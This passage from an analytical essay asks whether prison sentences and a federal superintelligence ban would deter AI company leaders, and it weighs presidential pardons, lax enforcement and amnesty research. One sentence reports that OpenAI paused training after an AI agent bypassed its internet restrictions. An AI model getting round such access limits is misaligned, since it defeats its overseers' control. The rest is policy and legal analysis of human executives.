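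No leader of a major AI company seems to have asked for criminal penalties, but politicians have. On the day Amodei's first essay came out, Representative Ro Khanna of California said that people whose AI does illegal things "should either face liability or criminal sanction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment when Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Amodei's five proposals would regulate companies and their models, but he has not said whether company leaders should go to prison for breaking the rules.

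### Stopping by choice

In the summer of 2026 the companies began to slow down voluntarily. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks. In late September it again stopped training its most capable models after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October release of the next version.

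Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August. In November it put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial", because American companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would give up half its lead by waiting six weeks.

These pauses are the best evidence that the leaders will make sacrifices for safety rather than keep building no matter what. But each company paused after trouble with its own systems, when continuing could have led to another break-in, a lawsuit or worse. Each leader also decided for himself when it was safe to resume, whereas under a ban the government would decide, and the pause might never end.

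Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, as Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*. So Amodei is prepared to wait at least four times as long if everyone else must wait too. That is what one would expect from a leader whose main reason for hurrying is the competition, though he may have asked Congress for more than he expected to get.

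### Broken promises and broken laws

Anthropic's behaviour in February 2026 fits the same explanation. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its 2023 promise to pause development from a new version of its safety policy, and would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that such one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

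This reversal does not show that Amodei would break a law. Anthropic had written the promise itself and could lawfully change it, which it did openly. The law does not excuse a company because its rivals are ahead, and a statute would bind those rivals too. The episode does suggest that a leader might respond to a law that became inconvenient by pressing Congress to change it.

The companies' record under existing law is more troubling. In June 2025 federal judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. He ruled that training on books it had bought was lawful but that building a library from pirated copies was not. He wrote that Anthropic could have bought the books but had wanted to avoid what Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog". The company settled the authors' claims for $1.5 billion, about eight days of revenue at its rate in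 the third quarter of 2026.

Other companies have taken similar risks. According to court filings, Meta's AI team used a pirate library after the question was escalated to Zuckerberg. In Memphis, xAI ran dozens of gas turbines without air permits, claiming that temporary turbines did not need them.

In all these cases the company could argue that the law was unsettled, and the practical risk was a lawsuit or a fine. Profit-motivated offenders also take legal risks when the expected penalty is small, so the cases give little reason to think that the same leaders would ignore a clear ban backed by prison. They do show that Anthropic took a legally questionable shortcut to save time despite a sincere concern for humanity.

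In one case, the law seems to be holding back something Amodei thinks the mission requires. He believes an agreement between companies to slow down would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but American antitrust law might treat it as a cartel, and the executives could go to prison. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for an exemption. Altman thought the companies could begin some of the work without one.

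Amodei asked for permission, whereas a conviction offender in his position might have made the agreement secretly and defended it later as necessary. His request is weaker evidence of respect for the law than it seems, because obeying antitrust law also suits Anthropic, which makes more money if it does not slow down. His dispute with the Pentagon hurt him more. In February 2026 he refused to lift Anthropic's restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Amodei was willing to accept harm for a principle, and he defended it by lawful means.

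### What Musk has said about prison

No head of a leading AI company appears to have said publicly whether he would go to prison to finish an AI system. Musk has come closest to the subject, though he was talking about other things.

On 7 October 2024, a month before the presidential election, Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he would be in serious trouble if Donald Trump lost. "How long do you think my prison sentence is going to be?" he asked, and wondered whether he would see his children. The two men were laughing. Musk was talking about the consequences of backing Trump, and he did not say he had committed a crime or would accept punishment for one. If he was at least half serious, he thought his chance of going to prison depended on who was president. Someone who believes that will think more about the next election than about the maximum sentence in a statute.

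In May 2020 Musk reopened Tesla's car factory in California despite a county health order requiring it to stay closed. He announced on Twitter that he was breaking the county's rules and would be on the production line, and added, "If anyone is arrested, I ask that it only be me." Breaking the order was a minor offence. Trump publicly supported him, nobody was arrested, and within days the county agreed to let the plant open with safety measures.

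Musk, who now leads an AI company, broke the law openly and invited arrest, much as a protester might. He thought the order was unjust, but he also had a commercial interest in defying it. The penalty was tiny, and he could reasonably expect that no sheriff would jail him. The incident shows that Musk will defy an order when he expects officials to give way, but it is poor evidence of what he would do if he faced 20 years in prison.

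### Whether a rule for everyone would satisfy them

On the more hopeful reading, these leaders race because they think someone worse will win if they stop. A law that bound everyone would remove that reason. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Anthropic's 14-day wait and its abandoned pledge also support this reading.

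On the other reading, the leaders would still trust their own judgment under any rule. They might see a ban as one more mistake by people who understand the technology less than they do. The 2017 argument over control supports this view of Musk, as does the habit of founding a new laboratory whenever an existing one seems untrustworthy.

Amodei's statements do not show clearly which reading fits him. In his second essay he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons, only the first of which is about rivals: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Thezvi wished that Amodei would say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and presumed that he would not.

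Whether an executive would obey probably depends on the rule. Amodei has proposed speed limits, inspections and a government power to stop dangerous models, so he would presumably obey a law that imposed them on all American companies. A permanent ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would prevent the benefits he has worked towards since 2014. If the ban bound only the United States, as Sanders and Casar's bill would at first, he would also still fear authoritarian states.

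Disliking a law is very different from committing a crime. Amodei has also written of building AI safely that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is reassuring about his intentions, but he would still be the one to decide, and thezvi doubts that he would recognise when to stop.

The leaders differ too much for the threat of prison to work equally well on all of them. Amodei and Hassabis seem driven by a mission, and have so far pursued it mostly through lawful means. Altman has usually sought agreement with the authorities, though his motives puzzled even his co-founder. Zuckerberg talks less about catastrophe and more about competition, so he may respond to the threat much as other executives do. Musk has the clearest record of defying officials.

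None of these leaders has behaved like someone preparing to build a forbidden system in secret. Judging by the pirated books and the gas turbines, a company is more likely to claim that its system falls outside the ban and carry on while the lawyers argue. The bill's vague terms would make that easy. A leader who did this could sincerely believe he was obeying the law, and would fear prison only if he thought a prosecutor would disagree and was free to act.

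## Presidential pardons and political protection in the United States

A federal prosecutor's freedom to act depends partly on the president, who appoints and can dismiss the attorney general. Even after a conviction, the president can cancel the sentence. Since January 2025, Donald Trump has granted clemency to several company founders, including some who had not yet served any prison time. An AI leader thinking of breaking a federal ban might hope for the same help.

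### What a pardon can and cannot do

Article II of the US Constitution lets the president pardon "Offences against the United States, except in Cases of Impeachment". The power covers only federal crimes, so states can still prosecute under their own laws. Any crime in the Sanders and Casar bill would be federal, so a president could pardon it.

President Andrew Johnson pardoned Augustus Garland, a lawyer who had sat in the Confederate Congress, but a law still kept former Confederates from practising in federal courts. In *Ex parte Garland* (1866), the Supreme Court sided with Garland. It held that a president can pardon an offence at any time after someone commits it, even before prosecutors bring a charge, and that Congress can neither limit a pardon's effect nor exclude any class of offenders. Congress therefore could not make people who violate an AI ban ineligible for pardons. It can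 investigate, impeach the president or propose a constitutional amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Pardons*, but it cannot overturn a pardon.

A pardon can come early enough to prevent a trial. Gerald Ford pardoned Richard Nixon before anyone had charged him, and George H.W. Bush pardoned two officials in the Iran-contra affair before their trials, as the National Constitution Center recounts. But a president cannot pardon future crimes. An AI executive who wanted protection before he started building would have to rely on a promise of a pardon, which no court would enforce. He would also have to give up the banned model after the pardon, because the bill bans possession too.

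The Department of Justice's *Effects of a Presidential Pardon* (1995) concluded that a full pardon cancels restitution, the money a court orders an offender to pay victims, if they have not yet received it. A president can also cancel unpaid fines and forfeitures. Money already paid is much harder to recover. In *United States v. Hager* (Chutkan, 2025), a judge refused to refund $570 to a man Trump had pardoned over the January 2021 Capitol riot. ABC News reported a similar ruling against Jason Galanis, a fraudster who sought the return of the $2 million he had paid.

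A pardon does not directly lift civil liability (Congressional Research Service, 2017), so victims and shareholders can still sue. Those lawsuits could be very expensive for an executive who had hidden an illegal project from investors.

A pardon's effect on a ban from an industry is less clear. In its opinion, the Justice Department distinguishes a penalty for a conviction, which a pardon removes, from a judgment that someone's conduct makes them unfit for a position, which a pardon may leave in place. For example, a state bar can discipline a pardoned lawyer if it decides for itself that his conduct was unethical. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator might keep a pardoned leader out of the industry if it could refuse a licence to anyone who had built a forbidden system, convicted or not. Garland's case shows the limit of this approach, because the Court treated his exclusion from practice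 as a punishment even though it was not labelled as one.

A president can also attach conditions to clemency. Nixon halved the 13-year sentence of the union leader Jimmy Hoffa on condition that he stay out of union management for several years, and a federal court upheld the condition. A president could free an AI executive on similar terms, which would preserve the law's incapacitating effect. Trump has sometimes waived conditions instead. His order freeing Carlos Watson, the founder of Ozy Media, specified "no further fines, restitution, probation or other conditions", according to CBS News' *Trump's pardons cost victims and taxpayers $1.3 billion*.

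### Changpeng Zhao and Binance

In November 2023 Changpeng Zhao, the founder and head of Binance, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme. He resigned, and Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion to settle the government's charges. *Trump pardons Binance founder Changpeng Zhao* (Weiss, 2025) quotes an employee who joked in an internal message that Binance should advertise to people who found it too hard to launder drug money. Prosecutors asked for three years in prison, but the judge gave Zhao four months, which he served in 2024.

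That September, Trump and his sons launched a cryptocurrency business called World Liberty Financial. Trump reported earning more than $57 million from it in 2024, according to the Associated Press report *Trump pardons Binance founder Changpeng Zhao* (Weissert, 2025). The business issues USD1, a stablecoin (a digital token meant to always be worth one dollar). In 2025, World Liberty announced that an investment fund in the United Arab Emirates would use $2 billion of USD1 to buy a stake in Binance. A stablecoin's issuer can invest buyers' dollars and keep the interest. At an interest rate of 4%, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year as long as nobody redeemed the tokens.

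Meanwhile, Zhao was campaigning for clemency and said publicly that he had asked for a pardon. Bloomberg's *How Zhao's Binance Aided Trump Family Crypto Venture* (2025) describes a months-long bid. Binance also hired a lobbyist who was a friend of Donald Trump Jr. and paid the lobbyist's firm $450,000 that autumn, according to lobbying disclosures. Trump signed the pardon on 22 October 2025.

The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the Biden administration had prosecuted Zhao as part of a "war on cryptocurrency" and that the case involved no fraud allegations or identifiable victims. NBC News' *Trump's pardons forgive financial crimes* reports that Trump told CBS he had "no idea who [Zhao] is" and had heard that Zhao was a victim. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the pardon corruption. In May 2026, Democrats in Congress began asking whether "pay-to-play dynamics" had influenced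 this pardon and others, according to Rep. Dave Min's office's *Trump pardon recipients face congressional investigation over "pay-to-play" questions* (2026).

Leavitt was right that Zhao had admitted a compliance failure, not fraud. But a president has a serious conflict of interest when he pardons the founder of a company whose business earns his family money. The public record shows that conflict but does not prove that anyone traded the pardon for money.

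Zhao had already served his whole sentence, so the pardon removed his conviction but did not shorten his time in prison. He could hardly have expected a pardon when he broke the law, because Trump was then a critic of cryptocurrency. His case is therefore not evidence that hope of clemency led him to offend. But later offenders can see from it that a rich founder can plead guilty, keep his fortune and eventually clear his record.

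### Founders who had more to gain

Other founders had more prison time ahead of them when Trump intervened.

| Founder | Sentence | Prison served before clemency | Date of clemency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Levandowski, self-driving-car engineer | 18 months | None | January 2021 |
| Ross Ulbricht, Silk Road | Life | More than 11 years | January 2025 |
| Arthur Hayes, Benjamin Delo and Samuel Reed, BitMEX | Probation | No prison term to serve | March 2025 |
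| Trevor Milton, Nikola | Four years | None | March 2025 |
| Changpeng Zhao, Binance | Four months | All of it | October 2025 |
| David Gentile, GPB Capital | Seven years | 12 days | November 2025 |

Levandowski's case is the closest to AI. He helped start Google's self-driving-car project and copied thousands of its files before leaving to found a company that Uber soon bought. He had set up a church devoted to an AI god, but he stole the files for his business. After he pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret, Judge William Alsup rejected home confinement, saying it would give a green light to every brilliant engineer who wanted to steal secrets. Alsup let him delay prison until the pandemic eased, and he had not served a day when Trump pardoned him in the last hours of Trump's first term. The White House named the investor Peter Thiel among Levandowski's supporters. The pardon did not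 cancel the $179 million Levandowski owed Google after a private arbitration, a debt that had already driven him into bankruptcy.

Milton also went free without serving any of his sentence. A jury had convicted him in 2022 of lying to investors in Nikola, his hydrogen-truck company, and he remained on bail while he appealed. Trump pardoned him about two weeks after prosecutors asked the judge to make him repay investors about $660 million, so the judge never ruled on the request. *Trump's pardons wipe out payments to defrauded victims* (Reinhard and Schaffer, 2025) describes one investor, a Salt Lake City businessman who had put more than $100,000 into the company.

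The slow legal process helped both men. Almost four years passed between Milton's indictment and his pardon, nearly a full presidential term. An AI executive who could afford good lawyers and stay out on bail might delay prison until a friendlier president took office. In July 2025, The Marshall Project (2025) counted at least nine people whom Trump had pardoned before or shortly after they reported to prison.

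The BitMEX founders pleaded guilty in 2022 to running their cryptocurrency exchange without proper checks against money laundering. Trump pardoned them, although none had a prison term to cancel. He also pardoned their company, two months after a judge had fined it $100 million. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of Trump, says he was the first president to give a corporation a full pardon. For a mission-driven leader, this precedent could matter more than Zhao's pardon, because a pardon for the company could save the organisation. A president could cancel the bill's "corporate death penalty" if it were a criminal sentence. A pardon would not block a civil action, but the attorney general could decline to bring one.

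Ulbricht had mixed motives. He made millions from Silk Road, an online market he created that was used largely for illegal drugs, but he also described it as an experiment in living free of government coercion. Libertarians campaigned for his release, and Trump promised them in May 2024 to free him. The Department of Justice's *Clemency Grants by President Donald J. Trump (2025-Present)* (2025) dates the pardon to 21 January 2025, the day after Trump took office. It also lists pardons two days later for anti-abortion activists who had blockaded clinics, including Joan Bell, who had received a 27-month sentence. A mission can therefore help an offender get clemency if the president or his voters sympathise with it. But Ulbricht waited more than 11 years for his pardon, and he could not have known in 2013 that he would get one.

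Trump has also refused clemency to some people who wanted it. In January 2026 he told the New York Times that he would not pardon Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried's parents had explored ways to obtain clemency, and he had given Tucker Carlson a friendly interview from jail. Trump also ruled out pardoning Robert Menendez, a former Democratic senator serving 11 years for bribery, although Menendez had praised Trump's complaints about political prosecutions. Bankman-Fried had been one of the largest donors to Democrats, and he lost his fortune when FTX collapsed, while Binance survived Zhao's conviction and could pay lobbyists. A law that dissolved an AI company might also leave its leader with less to spend on seeking a pardon, though the richest leaders have large fortunes outside their companies.

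### Counting the clemency

On 3 December 2026 Trump signed 63 more pardons and commutations, many of them for drug offenders. He had already issued about 220 pardons in his second term, besides those for more than 1,500 people charged over the Capitol riot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump signs 63 pardons and commutations* (2026). Barack Obama issued 212 pardons in eight years, and Joe Biden about 80 in four. Biden commuted far more sentences, 4,165, many of them for nonviolent drug offenders.

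In the best available count of white-collar cases, the New York Times found in March 2026 that Trump had granted clemency over his two terms to more than 70 people convicted in cases involving federal fraud charges. IBTimes UK's *Trump Granted Clemency to Over 70 Convicted Fraudsters* reports that the newspaper separately counted nearly three dozen pardons and commutations in the first year of Trump's second term for people accused of fraud. The two figures may overlap.

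Federal courts sentence roughly 5,000 people a year for fraud, theft and embezzlement, so three dozen is less than 1% of them. That percentage is a poor guide to an AI executive's chances, because few of those sentenced had founded a large company or knew anyone in the White House. Nobody has published figures on how often such people win pardons.

Estimates of the money that victims have lost vary greatly. CBS News reviewed more than 160 clemency orders issued between January 2025 and October 2026, leaving out those connected with the Capitol riot and the 2020 election. IBTimes UK's *Crime Victims Left Outraged* gives its results:

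| Money affected | Amount |
|---|---|
| Restitution that courts had ordered for victims | $119.4 million |
| Fines owed to a federal fund for crime victims | Nearly $120 million |
| Restitution that prosecutors had requested but no judge had yet ordered | $665.8 million |
| Debts that other defendants still owe jointly | $170.9 million |
| Total | About $1.08 billion |

The $119.4 million is the safest figure for restitution lost, because courts had already ordered it. Milton's case accounts for about 60% of the larger total, and a judge might have ordered much less than prosecutors wanted. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) put the loss at nearly $1.7 billion by including forfeitures. By comparison, Biden's clemency cancelled about $14,000 of restitution in four years, according to Justice Department records that CBS cited, because most of his commutations left financial penalties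 in place.

The usual procedure would have ruled out many of these grants. Applicants for a pardon are supposed to wait five years after release, show remorse and repay their victims. The Justice Department's lawyers also consider whether a pardon risks "undermining the deterrent effect of the conviction". But the president doesn't have to follow these rules, and CBS found that about 70% of Trump's second-term grants had bypassed the department's pardon office. In March 2025 he dismissed the office's head, Liz Oyer. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Do House Democrats Say Trump Pardons Cost Crime Victims $1.7 Billion?* reports that a department spokesperson responded to the criticism by saying that presidents of both parties had granted clemency without consulting the department.

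As the official process has lost influence, access has become more valuable. The House Democrats quote Marty Obst, a former Trump campaign official who lobbies for clemency, as saying there is "a legal process and a political process". By CBS's count, Milton and his wife gave almost $3 million to pro-Trump groups about five months before his pardon. The banker Julio Herrera Velutini received a pardon in January 2026 after his daughter gave $3.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. Milton said his pardon "was not tied to anything", and a White House official said donations played no part.

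A president may also pardon people without money or friends because he dislikes the law they broke. In December, Trump, who has long opposed environmental regulation, pardoned nine people for violating the Clean Air Act. A president who thought an AI ban was a mistake might likewise pardon people convicted under it. He could even pardon all of them at once, as Jimmy Carter did with men who had evaded the draft during the Vietnam War.

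### Help short of a pardon

An executive does not need a pardon if nobody prosecutes him. In February 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause enforcement of the main law against bribing foreign officials, and in June the department resumed enforcement with narrower priorities. The department also disbanded its cryptocurrency enforcement team. Weiss reports cuts to enforcement units at the two main financial regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

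According to the campaign group Public Citizen, the administration cancelled or froze 159 enforcement actions against 166 companies in its first year (Common Dreams, January 2026). The group estimated that the companies avoided $3.1 billion in penalties. A third of the companies had ties to the administration, such as donations towards the new White House ballroom. The rest apparently had none, which suggests that a general preference for lighter enforcement explains more of these cases than personal favours do.

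The administration has been tougher on some kinds of fraud. In November 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche announced action in more than 400 cases against scam networks, involving over 800 defendants. Those networks typically cheat people online or by telephone, so the head of an established company can infer little about his own risk from their prosecution. Neither Blanche's figures nor Public Citizen's show whether prosecutors are charging fewer executives overall. Researchers at Syracuse University who track federal cases had reported a long decline in white-collar prosecutions well before Trump returned to office.

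A friendly settlement can have almost the same effect as a pardon. Roger Ver, an early Bitcoin investor, was charged with evading tax on his holdings. He hired Roger Stone, a long-standing Trump ally, to lobby for him, and in October 2025 the Justice Department agreed to drop the case if he paid about $50 million. That covered what the government said he owed, with penalties, but he avoided a trial and any risk of prison.

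Officials could also protect an AI company by enforcing the law weakly. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the president would choose the head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence. A secretary who disliked the law could send few inspectors, making violations less likely to be detected in time.

### AI companies and the White House

Trump opposes restrictions on AI and has dealt with its leaders largely through personal agreements. In September 2026 he said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 29 September he and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says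 top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The accord gives its signatories no immunity. It might make a later prosecution easier, because an executive who had read an auditor's warning could not claim ignorance of the risk, but a favourable audit would help him argue that he had not been reckless. The accord's more immediate value to the companies may be political, since a president who has publicly praised their self-policing would find it awkward to support criminal charges for the same work.

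AI leaders have also given far more money to politics than most people who received pardons. Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Trump. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. in 2025, roughly eight times what CBS reported that the Miltons gave. Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Google, Meta and Microsoft donated to his White House ballroom.

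Companies have many lawful reasons to make these gifts, such as seeking contracts, permits for data centres and a say in regulation, and there is no evidence that any AI leader gave money to obtain a future pardon. Not all the industry's money has gone to Trump's side. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. But a donor may reasonably expect officials to answer his calls, and a leader under investigation would find that access useful whatever his original reason for giving.

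### Why a leader could not rely on protection

A president's support can end quickly, so a leader who began a forbidden project believing he had it might lose it before the project was finished. Musk was one of Trump's closest advisers until they quarreled publicly in June 2025 and Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. They later reconciled. The government can also turn against a leading AI company quickly, as it did in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, although Anthropic joined the White House accord seven months later.

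An informal promise of clemency can also prove worthless, because an executive who received one would have no way to hold the president to it. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump had told aides he would pardon everyone who had come near the Oval Office, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Has Wiped £1.5B in Victim Repayments With Pardons*. Leavitt responded that the newspaper should learn to take a joke, and said the president's pardon power was absolute.

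Presidents also leave office, and protection short of a pardon lasts only while the officials who provide it are in office. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge. If officials ignored an offence committed in 2027, their successors could prosecute it from January 2029 until 2032. Only a pardon would rule that out, so an executive would want his allies to grant one before they left, but asking for it could draw attention to a crime that nobody had noticed.

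An executive can account for this uncertainty when he estimates his chance of clemency. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that a sympathetic president will be in office when he needs help, and a 60% chance that such a president would give it. His chance of clemency is then 30%. The detection rate needed to deter the profit-motivated executive in the earlier example would rise only from 15% to 20%, so political uncertainty preserves much of the law's effect on him. The law would deter an executive less if he overestimated his own importance to the president, and successful founders may be especially prone to that mistake.

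### The November 2026 midterms

The Democrats won about 255 seats in the House and at least 54 in the Senate in the elections of 3 November 2026, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). From January they will be able to investigate the administration, block legislation and hold up Trump's appointments (Financial Express, *US Midterms 2026*, 2026). But they cannot stop him from pardoning anyone, and even if the House impeached him, removing him would take two-thirds of the Senate.

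The most immediate change is that Democrats, now in the majority, can issue subpoenas. When they began their inquiry into pardons in May 2026, they were in the minority and could only send letters. A witness who lies to Congress commits a crime. Prosecutors in a later administration would also have access to anything the inquiry uncovers about an executive's dealings with the White House. The hearings could make clemency more embarrassing to grant, but they might also lead Trump to pardon allies before anyone charges them.

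Musk's political donations may have strengthened his position with the president while giving the new Democratic majority in Congress a reason to examine him. He gave $158 million to a committee that supported Ken Paxton, the Republican who lost the Texas Senate race to James Talarico, according to Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results*. Talarico said the result showed that Texas was "not for sale". Axadle's *Democrats win the US House, taking full control of Congress* lists Musk among the people whom Democrats might now investigate.

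The elections make it easier for Sanders and Casar to get a vote on their bill, but Trump has promised to veto any legislation that Democrats pass. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. Even with every Democrat's support, the bill would need about 35 Republicans in the House and as many as 13 in the Senate. Unless Trump changed his mind, a federal ban would probably have to wait for his successor to take office in January 2029.

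In that case, Trump could not pardon anyone for violating the ban, because nobody could have violated it before he left office. A president who had just signed the ban would be unlikely to pardon the first executive to violate it. But a prosecution that began in 2030 could easily last beyond the 2032 election, which would give the defendant good reason to keep appealing until he knew who had won.

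## What happens when offenders expect clemency

Clemency weakens deterrence only if people expect it when they are deciding whether to offend. A defendant who draws out his appeals in the hope of a friendlier president has already committed his crime. Nobody can observe what executives privately expect, but researchers have studied how ordinary offenders respond when governments grant clemency to thousands of people at once.

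### Italy's collective pardon

In July 2006 the Italian parliament took three years off the sentences of most prisoners to relieve overcrowding, and almost 22,000 of them went free on 1 August. But anyone who committed another crime within five years, and was sentenced to more than two years for it, would also have to serve the time the pardon had spared them.

*The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) followed 20,950 former prisoners who had been released with part of their sentences suspended. Of two men with the same original sentence who left prison on the same day, the one who had entered a year later faced an extra year if he reoffended. This difference was close to random because it depended on when each man had entered prison. Over seven months, 11.5% of the former prisoners returned to prison on a new charge. Each additional month of suspended punishment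 reduced the chance of reoffending by 0.16 percentage points, or about 1.3% of the average rate.

The study is only indirect evidence about expected clemency, because it measures how people respond to expected punishment. Parliament had restricted the pardon to crimes committed before 2 May, so nobody could commit a crime that summer and expect to be pardoned for it, and the pardon increased the expected punishment for a new crime. Expecting clemency lowers expected punishment, so it should increase offending. Drago and colleagues estimated that expecting a 50% longer sentence would reduce reoffending by about 35%. If people respond as strongly to a reduction in expected punishment, a 30% chance of a pardon would increase offending by roughly a fifth.

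The estimate is a very rough guide to how an executive would respond. Former prisoners who faced an extra month if they reoffended had also served a month less, and the estimate rests on the assumption that serving less time made no difference. Most had committed theft or drug offences, only about 1% had a degree, and all of them already knew what prison was like. Those with relatively long original sentences did not seem to respond to the threat of extra time. The pardon excluded people convicted of terrorism, so the study has no data on the offenders who most resemble someone breaking the law for a cause.

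Voters may limit how freely politicians grant clemency. *The Political Cost of Being Soft on Crime* (Drago, Galbiati and Sobbrio, 2020) studied the same pardon and found that voters judged politicians by its observed effects. A president concerned about his party's next election might hesitate to pardon an AI executive whose system had caused visible harm. He would have less to fear if officials had stopped the project before it harmed anyone.

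### French drivers before elections

French motorists are a better test because they expected forgiveness before they offended. New governments traditionally cancelled minor traffic offences after a presidential election, so drivers could guess that they would not have to pay for a ticket they got in the months before one. In May 1988 the interior minister, Pierre Joxe, blamed "irresponsible hopes for an amnesty" for a rise in offences and accidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *French Urged to Drive Responsibly*.

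The Los Angeles Times' *Fondest French Election Hope* reported that a road-safety group had counted 652 more deaths in the first months of 1988 than in the same period of 1987. That count doesn't allow for weather or heavier traffic. A more careful study, later commissioned by a government expert committee, put the excess deaths in the months before the election at 4% to 5% in 1988 and 2% to 3.5% in 1995, according to the transport ministry's answer to a parliamentary question (Domergue, *Question écrite n° 117864*, 2007). France had 9,855 road deaths in 1987, so even a 5% increase over a full year would mean fewer than 500 extra deaths.

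The effect was smaller in 1995, for reasons that are not obvious. The amnesty that year excluded the more dangerous driving offences, according to the reply to Guillet's *Question écrite n° 71930*, but parliament passed it after the election. The exclusion could therefore explain the difference only if drivers had expected it.

The evidence from 2002 is mixed. From January to April, just before the election, 37% of drivers exceeded the speed limit by more than 10 km/h, compared with about 33% in the four months before and the four months after. But road deaths in January and February were 3% lower than a year earlier, according to a ministerial reply published by the Assemblée nationale. By then the national road-safety council had asked every candidate to renounce the amnesty, and President Chirac had said he would not forgive life-threatening offences. The amnesty law passed that August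 was the most restrictive France had adopted for traffic offences, according to the Assemblée nationale. Nicolas Sarkozy ended the practice in 2007.

The ministry warned that the effect of an amnesty is hard to isolate from many other influences. Deaths may also understate how much drivers' behaviour changed, since illegal parking, one of the offences most often forgiven, rarely causes deaths. The French figures are still the most direct evidence that some people break the law more when they expect forgiveness. But they concern small fines and an amnesty that drivers thought almost certain, whereas an AI executive would be relying on one politician's decision to avoid years in prison.

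French drivers could also get individual favours. In a 2001 survey of nearly 14,000 employees of the national utility company, a third of the men and a fifth of the women said they had once had a ticket "fixed". Those who had were more likely than their colleagues to speed, drink and drive, and have serious accidents. Bad drivers get more tickets and therefore have more reason to ask for favours, so the survey cannot show whether the favours made their driving worse.

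### Tax and building amnesties

When amnesties are repeated, people learn to wait for the next one. The economists James Alm, Michael McKee and William Beck tested this in 1990 in a laboratory experiment where volunteers earned money and reported it for tax. After an amnesty, the volunteers paid less of what they owed unless enforcement also became stricter. Alm and Beck later found that Colorado's 1985 amnesty had no lasting effect on tax revenue. Taxpayers there may have had little reason to expect another one.

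Builders in some countries have had good reason to expect clemency. Italy forgave illegal construction in 1985, 1994 and 2003, and Turkey has done so many times, including just before its 2018 elections. How much illegal building these amnesties encouraged is hard to measure, because officials often learn that a building is illegal only when its owner applies for amnesty.

Similarly, the first pardon under an AI ban would free one leader, but it would also lead the others to revise their estimates of how the government would treat them. A president who wanted to limit the damage could tighten inspections at the same time, as in Alm and colleagues' experiment.

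### Political donations and lighter penalties

An executive can try to improve his own chances without waiting for a general amnesty. Fulmer, Knill and Yu (2023), in *Negation of Sanctions*, studied American executives accused of fraud and added up the political contributions each executive and his company's political action committee made during the fraud. Every additional $10,000 a year in contributions was associated with a 2.67% lower probability of a criminal investigation, 53 fewer days banned from running a public company and, among executives whom prosecutors charged, 89 fewer days in prison.

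Donors may differ from other executives in ways that earn them leniency. Fulmer and colleagues considered whether officials were lenient because donors had otherwise managed their companies well or had good compliance records, and concluded that neither fully explained the pattern. The pattern also held when they used a 2002 campaign finance law that changed how much people could give. Their measure of contributions is logarithmic, so each further $10,000 counts for less, and the 89-day figure can't be scaled up in proportion to Greg Brockman's $25 million gift.

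Contributions seemed to help executives partly by delaying cases until officials settled for less. They also shifted punishment from the executive to the company. An offender motivated by profit would welcome that, but a leader driven by a mission might not.

Chief executives appear to seek political influence while they are offending. Their personal contributions were 88.9% higher in years for which regulators later found accounting misconduct, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are CEO Political Donations Linked to the Risk of SEC Enforcement Actions?* (2022). After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts, contributions during misconduct rose by almost twice as much as before, according to a paper from the SFU Beedie School of Business. A 20-year sentence for AI executives could likewise lead them to spend more on political protection,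 which would offset part of the sentence's deterrent effect.

Most of this research covers people whom regulators eventually caught, so it misses anyone whose connections prevented an investigation and anyone who obeyed the law. It therefore does not show that having friends in politics leads people to commit fraud.

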